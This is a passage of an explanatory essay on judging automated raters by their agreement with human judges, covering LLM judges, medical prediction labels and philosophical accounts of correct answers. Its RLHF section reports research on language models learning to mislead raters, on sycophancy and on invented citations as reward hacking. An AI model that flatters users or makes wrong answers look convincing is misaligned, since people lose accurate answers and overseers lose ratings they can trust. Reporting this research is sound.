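The judge would look fairly good to a developer with only the experts' ratings and useless to one with only the crowdworkers'. A better model would not have agreed more with the crowdworkers. Across six versions of the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

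The crowdworkers agreed with one another too closely to have been clicking at random. The reliability of their average coherence rating was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts. Page's correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 (0.568 ÷ √0.79) and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03 (0.030 ÷ √0.83). The correction removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If the raters all respond to the same wrong thing, their agreement still counts as evidence that the ratings are good.

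The data are meant for comparing the 16 systems, but Narayanan found that differences between the systems accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. They accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings. Differences between the articles accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, about twice what chance would produce, so the crowdworkers may have been rating the story more than the summary. Researchers can run this check without correct answers, as long as they know which system produced each item.

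The comparison doesn't show that the experts were right, and whose ratings should count is a separate question. The crowdworkers also did only one round of ratings, while the experts rated everything twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. On a standard measure, agreement among the experts was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 among the crowdworkers, so choosing a panel by its agreement would have favored the crowdworkers after the first round and the experts after the second.

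Only one dataset supports this result, because few others allow the test. Narayanan examined 13 collections of ratings used to check LLM judges, and only this one kept two panels' ratings of each item separate and recorded which system had produced the item. The published ratings in many collections don't show whether panels disagreed.

### Judges that agree with themselves or with each other

A developer without human ratings might instead check whether a judge gives the same score twice. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small, older models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of 300 answers written by a very weak language model. Each judge scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent.

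Nine people scored the same answers, and the judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Llama was too generous by 23 points on average. Rater noise can't explain the gap, because the nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97. (Tiwari's title uses "reliability" to mean trustworthiness. In the psychologists' sense, these judges were highly reliable and had low agreement with people.)

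The consistency of an LLM judge depends partly on a setting that developers can adjust to control how much randomness goes into the model's output. In Sunkavalli's audit, that setting produced between 38 and 100 percent of the variation in repeated scores, depending on the model. Turning it down made the scores more repeatable but hardly changed how harsh they were. Averaging repeated scores has the same limit. It gives a more precise estimate of the score the model tends to give an essay, just as a model of a clinician applies the clinician's policy more consistently.

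Using several different models as judges is a better check, but the models are less independent than they seem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Three strong judges may therefore all approve a wrong answer because they share the same error.

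### Training on approval

Developers use human ratings to train language models as well as to test systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

Approval can rise for two reasons. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve by mistake. Then

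approval = *c* *t* + (1 − *c*) *f*.

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and raters approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. They then approve 66 percent of all its answers (0.54 + 0.12). If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60 percent of them, overall approval rises to 78 percent, even though the model still gets 40 percent of its answers wrong.

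Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) reported this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output on reading comprehension and programming tasks with known right answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) summarises one comparison in which RLHF raised performance as judged by the evaluators by 9.4 points, while the true score fell by 1.8. Wen and colleagues also reported that the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for reading and 18.3 percent for programming.

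Those figures are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the researchers reran one of the experiments with corrections, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But the best-known measurement of the effect no longer shows how large it is in normal training, or whether it occurs there at all.

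The case is better supported for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that it persists in leading models, and proves mathematically that a particular bias in raters' choices will lead a reward model to favour agreement over correctness. Training can then exaggerate the bias. Suppose raters prefer an answer that confirms the user's mistaken belief 55 percent of the time. A system that imitated the raters would give that answer equally often, but one that always picked the answer with the higher predicted approval would give it every time. In Cowgill's model of hiring, a recruiter's tendency becomes a fixed rule in the same way. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

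A rater's approval is most misleading when answers take a lot of work to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references, which can make an answer look well sourced. Raters can catch them only by looking them up, and raters who are comparing answers quickly tend not to.

### When agreement is a useful test

Testing for agreement is cheap and quick. A school can have its teachers mark 100 essays and compare their scores with a program's within days, whereas an employer may wait a year for performance ratings. In Sunkavalli's audit, only ten essays with human scores reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 167, and 100 essays reduced it to 160.

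Measuring agreement with human scores also catches gross failures. The smallest version of Narayanan's judge correlated with the experts at 0.13, and no developer who saw that figure would use it. In Sunkavalli's study, weighted kappa clearly changed in four of five model updates. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change a model's harshness without changing kappa, so that anyone monitoring kappa would miss them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5, scores fell by 133 points, and a check of kappa on 20 essays would have detected the change 77 percent of the time. Tracking the average score was more efficient and also showed the direction of the change.

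For some tasks, human raters are the best evidence available. An essay is supposed to inform or persuade readers, so careful readers' opinions of it are close to the criterion, much closer than a recruiter's vote is to an employee's later work. Perelman's case against e-rater also depends on human judgment, because people can see that the BABEL essays are nonsense. E-rater agreed with human graders on ordinary essays and would have disagreed with them sharply on BABEL essays, but its developers had not been comparing its scores with human scores on such essays.

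A developer can therefore make the test much stronger by choosing harder cases. Walsh and Ivan did this by altering answers in ways that should have a predictable effect on the score. For example, pasting in a second copy of an answer adds nothing to it, so a higher score must be a mistake, whatever score the original deserved. Collier's test at St George's had the same advantage.

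## Medical cases in which the choice of label changed the answer

In medicine, unlike essay grading, researchers can sometimes compare an expert's verdict with how long the patient lived or how much pain the patient reports, so developers often have a choice of labels. For Hodgkin's disease and knee pain, systems made better predictions when researchers trained them on what happened to patients or what they reported instead of doctors' verdicts. A system that selected patients for extra care didn't use doctors' verdicts as its label, but it still went wrong because it predicted medical bills instead of health.

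### Severity ratings and survival

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, discussed earlier, also compares two labels. A developer could use the features that doctors coded from biopsies to predict either the doctors' severity ratings or how long the patients lived. Only a formula fitted to survival times was useful for predicting survival. According to Dawes, the severity ratings had near-zero correlations with survival, some of them in the wrong direction.

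In terms of the lens model, *R*ₑ was above zero because the features carried information about survival, but *G* was close to zero because the doctors' weights had little relation to the best weights. A better label would have helped much less with the corn scorecard, where *R*ₑ was low.

Einhorn had survival times for all 193 patients because all of them had died, but the study can't show whether the ratings would have distinguished them from patients who recovered. Survival also depends on treatment, so a doctor could judge the disease correctly and still predict survival badly. Treatment can't fully explain the ratings' poor predictions, though, because the coded features predicted survival in the same patients.

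### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no sign of disease on the X-ray) to 4 (severe). Researchers developed the scale in the 1950s by studying white British people. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might make the same damage hurt more, or the grade might miss some of the damage.

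Emma Pierson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2021. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public research project, of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The participants had filled in a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). Black participants scored 10.6 points worse on average than the others, nearly all of whom were white.

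The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the other 1,295. During training, the network also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns.

To find how much of the gap in pain each measure of severity explained, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted pain from a patient's group and that measure. The weight on the group is the gap that remains between patients from different groups whose knees look equally bad on that measure.

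| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after allowing for the radiologists' grade | Gap after allowing for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

For the racial gap, the 95 percent confidence interval was 3 to 16 percent for the radiologists' grade and 33 to 56 percent for the network.

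Pierson's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, and it accounted for 87 percent of the variation in grades, a correlation of about 0.93. That network would have passed most tests of agreement, but because it copies the grades, it would probably explain about as little of the racial gap as they do. When the team sorted the pain-trained network's scores into five levels, each the same size as the corresponding grade, the levels matched the radiologists' grades only 49 percent of the time. Yet the sorted scores predicted pain better, accounting for 15 percent of its variation compared with 10 percent for the grades. Both measures leave most of the variation in pain unexplained.

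### Whether the cause is in the knee

One objection is that reported pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, which would contaminate the label. The researchers answer that the network saw only the X-ray. If stress leaves no trace on the image, it makes pain harder to predict but can't make the network score one knee worse than another. The National Academies published slides on the study, which state that if pain is predictable from the image of the knee, the pain is in the knee.

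But an X-ray can contain clues to things other than joint damage that accompany pain, such as body weight or the hospital that took the image. Pierson and colleagues found that the network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and also after they adjusted for weight, age, hospital site and other factors. When they trained the network on data from four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31 percent of the racial gap on average, compared with 7 percent for the grade.

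Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) later showed why such checks matter. Dartmouth Health, which led their study, reports that they trained networks on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate, although a knee shows no sign of either habit. They were using *shortcuts*, patterns in the images that happen to correlate with the answer. In *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, Murphy quotes Hill and colleagues' argument that discovery with such tools "demands far greater proof than simply showing a model found correlations". Pierson and colleagues offered more proof than that, but accounting for known shortcuts can't rule out unknown ones.

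The network could be using race itself as a shortcut. One of the study's checks, whether the network's score predicts pain among patients of the same race, doesn't rule this out. Suppose that stress makes every Black patient's pain six points worse, and that the network can identify from an X-ray which patients are Black. It will learn to predict pain six points worse for them, so adjusting for its score will remove six points from the gap, even though the cause is outside the knee. The score will still pass the check because it also reflects real damage.

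In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about 20 percent of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference to more diverse training data, but some of it could come from recognising race. About 20 percent is therefore a safer estimate than 43 percent for the share of the gap that comes from the knee, although even the network trained without Black patients could have learned signs of poverty.

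The evidence from other measurements is mixed. Among patients who started with the same radiologists' grade, a worse score from the network predicted a worse grade at later visits. The effect was small, but it suggests that the network had detected some physical disease. About a fifth of the observations included an MRI scan, which shows soft tissue that X-rays mostly miss. In that group, however, radiologists' readings of the scans explained 2 percent of the racial gap, while the network's score explained 52 percent. Either the standard MRI readings miss the same damage that the X-ray grade misses, or some of the network's score reflects something other than damage. The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

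### Who gets a new knee

The label matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee is considered for surgery if the patient has severe pain and a grade of at least 3. Under that rule, 11 percent of Black patients' knees qualified. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees rated severe the same, 22 percent qualified. They called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons decide. They also had no data on whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, which is the criterion for offering it and which a network that predicts pain accurately may not predict.

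More recent records from another health system show a similar mismatch between pain and grade. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients in Emory University's knee X-ray records into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had an average grade of only 2.5 but average pain of about 8 out of 10, and 54 percent of its patients were Black. An older group had an average grade of 2.9 and average pain of 4 out of 10, and 29 percent of its patients were Black. The first group was slower to get knee replacements than the older group, even after the researchers adjusted for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

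These results confirm the mismatch but do not show what causes the pain. The grades in the Emory data also came from a deep-learning system, not from radiologists reading each image. If the original scale misses some kinds of damage, a system that reproduces it will miss them too, and researchers who use its output to measure severity will have no other reading to compare it with.

In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (2026), two of the same researchers and their colleagues trained a system to infer cartilage and meniscus damage from ordinary X-rays, using MRI findings as the label instead. MRI findings describe the joint itself, so stress can't affect them. But if MRI readings omit whatever causes the extra pain, a system trained on them will miss it too.

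### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

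The software's label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seems more objective than a doctor's opinion, and sicker people generally have higher costs. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse results on measurements that do not depend on billing, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues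 suggest that other barriers, such as transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' biases, reduced the care that Black patients received.

The software did not use race as an input, so checking its inputs would not have revealed the problem. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. The Oracle Test from the first section reveals the fault, because even a perfect forecast of costs would give a lower score to someone who is ill but gets little treatment. Medical costs result from many human decisions, including whether the patient seeks care and what the doctor orders, although they are not themselves a judgment about the patient.

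### Changing the label

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new systems on the same kind of data by the same method, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients each system scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
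|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The systems differed much less in how well they found patients with high costs or many conditions, so a buyer comparing their overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

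The larger and better-known change in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation, not from changing the label. In it, the researchers replaced healthier White patients in the original software's top group with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which would not be available to a system predicting a year ahead.

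Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black, and the share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, regardless of the original score, would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. These simulations leave out some administrative reasons for enrolment, so they can't show exactly how much better the doctors could have done.

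The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the two teams were still working on an improved version.

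Counting chronic conditions doesn't fully solve the problem. A condition enters the records only if somebody diagnoses it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than they are. The count also measures how ill patients are, whereas the program is meant to find those who would benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume sicker patients benefit more. To test that assumption, a health system could offer places in the program at random to some patients at each level of illness and compare their later health with that of similar patients who were not offered one.

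The manufacturer also had a reason to predict costs, since reducing them is one of the program's aims. Predicting avoidable costs would serve that aim more directly, because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies and often increase spending on routine care. In the experiment, predicting avoidable costs also put many more Black patients in the top group than predicting total costs did.

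Costs remain a common label elsewhere. The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans using formulas that predict each member's health spending from their diagnoses and demographic details. If a group has received too little care in the past, such a formula may set payments too low for plans to treat its members properly. A policy brief from Stanford HAI proposes setting fairer spending targets for each racial and ethnic group and adjusting the formula to meet them. It reports that this need not reduce the formula's overall accuracy. Unlike in Obermeyer's experiment, the formula would still predict spending, but the amount that counts as correct would change.

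## Is there a right answer apart from what the judges say?

How long the Hodgkin's patients in Einhorn's study lived did not depend on how the doctors rated their biopsies, so the ratings could be wrong. It is less clear what could make an essay grade or an election result wrong. Whether a system can copy people faithfully and still miss the right answer depends on how far people's judgment determines that answer.

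### Three kinds of criterion

Suppose the insurance company wants to hire people who will stay for at least two years. Whether an applicant will stay is an *independent fact*, because the recruiters' votes do not determine it. The company can influence it later by treating its staff well or badly, and after two years anyone can check it against the payroll.

The company might also ask applicants for an essay and look for people who argue well. Arguing well is a *standard* that people apply by judgment. No later event will reveal the right grade, but graders can still misapply the standard, for example by missing a contradiction between an essay's evidence and its conclusion.

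Once hired, the claims handlers might elect a colleague to represent them on a safety committee. Whoever gets the most votes wins. The voters' decision creates the result, so there is no earlier fact about who the winner is for them to miss.

A vote can make one thing true even when the voters are mistaken about another. A hiring committee's vote determines who gets an offer, but the committee may be wrong about who will do the job well. Similarly, an election determines who wins, but the winner may be a poor representative.

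The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *perfect procedural justice*, there is a separate test of the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, two people who want equal shares of a cake can have one cut and the other choose. In *imperfect procedural justice*, there is a separate test but no procedure that is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, which should convict only the guilty but can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. In *pure procedural justice*, there is no separate test, and a fair procedure makes any result fair, as in a lottery.

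Hiring people who will stay is like the trial, because a careful committee can still choose someone who leaves in a month. A school that fills its last ten places by lottery is using pure procedural justice, so the only possible mistakes are in carrying out the lottery. A child who loses can complain if somebody left their name out, but not that the draw overlooked their ability.

People can disagree about whether a decision has a right answer apart from the procedure used to reach it. Morss argues against Rawls that pure procedural justice best represents what we want from a criminal justice system. But when new evidence shows that someone else committed a crime, people say that the court convicted the wrong person, even if the trial was fair. That complaint makes sense only if guilt doesn't depend on the verdict.

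### Being final and being right

Many institutions make one person's decision final. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart uses the scorer in a game to distinguish this finality from the power to create the right answer, which it can resemble.

Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. If they then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, the score is, in one sense, whatever the scorer says it is, since no other count affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If a cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake.

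Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer has nothing to get right or wrong. A cricket player who says that the team has 40 runs is applying the same rule as the scorer, but a player in scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will say.

A system trained on a scorer's past rulings predicts the scorer's rulings in both games. Accurate prediction is the most anyone could ask for in scorer's discretion, but in cricket, a system that predicts the scorer perfectly will also predict the scorer's mistakes.

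Hart tells which game people are playing by looking at how they treat departures from the rule. A rule exists if people generally follow it and criticise departures as wrong, even when they can't reverse them. If the scorer often ignores the rule and the players come to accept this, they are no longer playing cricket.

No higher court can correct the US Supreme Court, but that does not make its decisions right. Justice Robert Jackson seems to deny Hart's distinction in a remark from *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about federal courts re-examining state convictions: "we are infallible only because we are final." But he had just written that a higher court, if one existed, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He also wrote that reversal by a higher court does not prove that justice is better done, because different courts tend to see things differently. Likewise, when a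 senior recruiter overrules a junior one, the company needs other evidence to know which of them was right.

Hiring managers often have the final say too, which people call discretion. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out three meanings that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the word. It can mean that a decision takes judgment, that nobody can review it, or that no standard set by the relevant authority controls it. In Dworkin's example, if a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant can pick the wrong men, even if nobody ever checks. If the order is to take any five, no choice can breach it, though Dworkin adds that a choice can still be irrational or unfair. A manager whom the company has told to hire the best claims handlers can likewise pick the wrong people, even if the choice is final.

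### Hume's true judges

Hart's scorer has a written rule to apply, but an essay grader often has little more than a sense of what is good. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argues that such judgments can be wrong. He first sets out the opposing view, that everyone's taste is equally correct because a feeling of pleasure, unlike an opinion about a matter of fact, makes no claim about anything beyond itself. Hume replies that nobody believes this when the difference in quality is large, and that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem absurd.

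Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Both men would have failed a test of agreement, because they disagreed with the crowd and with each other. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to convince anyone. One judgment can therefore be better than another even when nobody can check.

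The key shows that the men detected something real, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. To settle that question, Hume relies on the responses of good judges, who need good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small differences), practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Their joint verdict is his standard of taste.

Most people fall short of at least one of these qualities, so their judgments can be wrong. Hume compares such judgments to those of a man with a fever, who would not trust his own palate. An essay grader might be inexperienced, dislike the writer's opinions, or forget what the work is for. Hume says that eloquence aims to persuade and history to instruct, and a critic should judge each by how well it does so. By this test, a grader who rewards a persuasive essay for its long words is making a mistake, even if every colleague does the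 same.

Hume also thinks some disagreements have no right answer. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty, and no standard could show that one of these preferences is correct. If two equally good graders differ only because one likes plain prose and the other likes ornament, a system that matches either one has made no error.

### Suitable judges in suitable conditions

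Philosophers now call accounts like Hume's *response-dependent*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains a version by the philosopher Crispin Wright, which starts from the formula

*x* is *F* if and only if *S* judges that *x* is *F*, under certain conditions.

Here *x* is a thing, *F* is a quality and *S* is a person. The formula can be true for two opposite reasons. People in good conditions judge a square table to be square because it is square, and it would be square even if nobody looked. Colour may work the other way, so that a rose is red because people in good conditions judge it to be red. Plato raised the same question about whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. In hiring, the question is whether the committee chose an applicant because she was the best, or she was the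 best because the committee chose her.

Even if judgments determine the quality, only judgments made in the right conditions count. For colour, Wright requires an attentive observer with normal eyesight and an object in full view and in good light, such as outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Someone who sees a rose under a green lamp can be wrong about its colour. *Response-Dependence Theories* notes that nobody in the debate thinks people's impressions are always right.

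The conditions must be specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* points out that a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting them, would believe that it is. The same holds for any quality, because perfect detectors are by definition those who get the answer right. A developer who defines a good essay as one that accurate graders would pass has said equally little. A useful account names conditions that somebody could check, such as that the graders read the whole essay, had enough time and did not know who wrote it.

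Judging can also change the thing judged. Wright's example is a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but when the light goes on, the chameleon turns green. Wright avoids the problem by applying the formula only where the conditions already hold, which leaves the chameleon's colour in the dark undecided. Similarly, an applicant who is calm with customers can become nervous in an interview. Better interviewers would agree more closely about the nervous person in front of them, but the company would still not know how that person behaves at work.

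Philosophers dispute how well the model of colour fits values. *Two conceptions of response-dependence* (2002) argues that the traditional account can't explain aesthetic and moral values and needs to be supplemented by a second. One difficulty is that readers can debate whether an essay deserves their admiration, whereas nobody asks whether a rose deserves to look red. But if an essay's quality depends on the response it deserves, graders have even more room to be wrong.

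### Whether an institution decides what merit is

Some people would object that merit is whatever the institution decides it is. An insurer decides whether its claims handlers should settle claims quickly or investigate them thoroughly, and a music school decides whether to look for soloists or teachers. On this view, the selectors' choices express the institution's decision, so a faithful copy of those choices can't be wrong about merit.

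Baseball gives this view some support. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, the space above home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest. Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, argues that whether a pitch did so is partly a matter of interpretation, although it sounds like an independent fact. In the 1970s, umpires began to set the top of the zone closer to the waist, even though nobody had changed the rule. Umpires of children's games call a taller zone than they would for adults, and one guide warns that the game would otherwise take all day.

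Tallarita argues that these departures follow reasons that people in the game share, such as keeping a balance between pitchers and batters, and don't come from poor eyesight. The league lowered the official zone in the late 1960s because pitchers had become too dominant, but no such reason is documented for the umpires' own change in the 1970s. Tallarita also rejects the umpire Bill Klem's view that a pitch "ain't nothing 'til I call it", because umpires answer to rules, shared practices and principles and can therefore make bad calls.

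In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal ball and strike calls to a camera system. The system's strike zone differs from both the written rule and the zone umpires call. The written zone is three-dimensional and depends on the batter's stance, while the system checks a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate and ignores stance. Umpires tend to call an oval zone, according to KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system*. A system trained on their past calls would have learned that oval zone.

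The league had adjusted the rectangle partly to fit what people in the game expected. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the league lowered the zone after players found it taller than they expected, and KTVU reports that the league raised the top in 2024 after pitchers complained. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from a group that grades umpires, says that there had been "no ground truth" for calls before and treats the new zone as a redefinition of a strike. The group estimates that its new method would count about two more of every 100 past calls as wrong, which would lower the umpires' measured accuracy even though their calls had not changed.

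So an institution can decide what counts as correct, as the league did by setting a standard, but any single call can still fail to meet that standard. The cameras' ruling is final, but it would still be wrong if they misplaced the ball. Similarly, a company can decide that it wants thorough investigators, but this doesn't make every applicant it hires thorough.

Inconsistent decisions are also a problem for the view that choices define merit. If two of the company's panels read the same 1,000 applications and disagree about 150, the view implies that those 150 people both have merit and lack it. A system can match only one panel on each of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 92.5 percent. A defender of the view can reply that merit lies in the panels' settled policy, not in each vote. This is a good reply because it counts noise as error, and a model of a judge would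 then be a better guide to merit than the judge's own decisions.

A settled policy can still include irrelevant factors, such as the penalty for non-European names at St George's. When the Commission exposed the penalty, the school accepted the findings and did not argue that a European surname was part of being a good medical student. The school had legal reasons to give way, but by Hart's test, people who criticise their own past choices as wrong recognise a standard separate from those choices.

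Defenders of the view can narrow it again, counting only the choices that an institution would stand by if it knew what had influenced them. But the view is then a response-dependent account in which full information is one of the suitable conditions. The system's training data contain the choices selectors actually made, which may not be the ones they would stand by.

An institution's choices can also conflict with its stated aims. The founders of the corn shows wanted to reward heavy crops, but the "fancy points" changed what won prizes without changing what made a crop heavy. If the organisers had declared the shows a beauty contest, the points would have been a proper part of the standard and yield would have been irrelevant. A private club that admits whomever its members like similarly has no standard beyond their preferences. Most employers and schools, however, say they want people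 who can do something, and whether a person can do it doesn't depend on whether the selectors choose them.

### When agreement counts

If the criterion is a fact independent of the judges, agreement with them is at best a temporary substitute for checking against that fact. Before the insurance company has retention records, a system's agreement with recruiters who are good at predicting who stays is some evidence that the system will be good at it too. Once the company knows who stayed, it can check the system's predictions directly, and whether the recruiters agreed no longer matters.

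For a standard such as arguing well, a system's agreement with the judges is evidence that it is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the judges worked. Suppose graders pass or fail 100 essays in a hurry, then grade them again with more time and without the writers' names, and change 20 verdicts. A developer who used the hurried verdicts as ground truth would count 20 errors against a system that matched every careful verdict, just as the insurance company would reject a system that was never wrong.

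The developer can also ask graders for reasons that other people can check, such as the sentence where an argument contradicts itself. A reason of this kind can show that one grader was right and the other nine were wrong.

Matching the judges' verdicts also doesn't show that a system applies the standard. Hart contrasts an adult who makes a correct chess move with a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. The moves are identical, but the adult and the baby differ in what they would do in other positions and in whether they could justify the move by the rules. E-rater had matched human graders on ordinary essays, and Perelman's nonsense essays tested what it would do with a different kind.

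When a decision creates the result, a prediction is correct if and only if it matches the decision. For example, a forecast of the claims handlers' election is correct if the person it predicts wins. But a forecast can't replace the vote. If the company cancelled the election and appointed the predicted winner, that person would not have won, even if the system had predicted every earlier election correctly.

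## Whose judgment should be the standard?

When a criterion depends partly on judgment, or nobody can check the outcome in time, a developer has to choose whose answers count as correct. The insurance company could use its most experienced recruiters, a majority of all its recruiters, or the people who will live with the decision. It could also use judges who work under better conditions than usual, or the manager accountable for the hire. These people will often disagree, so the choice affects what the system learns.

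### Experts

The best reason to prefer experts is a record of being right more often than other people. Where there are no outcomes to check their judgments against, a developer has to identify experts by their training or job title, which does not guarantee better answers to the specific question.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, compared medical experts with ordinary online workers at reading sentences from medical texts. Readers chose the relation, such as "treats" or "causes", that each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. The workers averaged 81 percent accuracy and the experts 79 percent. The experts tended to mark relations that they knew to be real but that the sentence did not express. For example, experts marked one sentence as expressing that haemophilia causes a joint disease, although it mentioned only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship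 between the two.

The experts' lower average comes entirely from one of the 12 relations, "associated with", on which they scored 31 percent and the workers 87 percent. Across the other 11, the experts averaged 84 percent and the workers 80 percent. So the results don't establish that crowds read medical texts better than experts do, but they do show that experts can use their knowledge to answer a different question from the one they were asked. Similarly, a recruiter who knows that a college usually trains its students well might credit an applicant with a skill the application doesn't mention.

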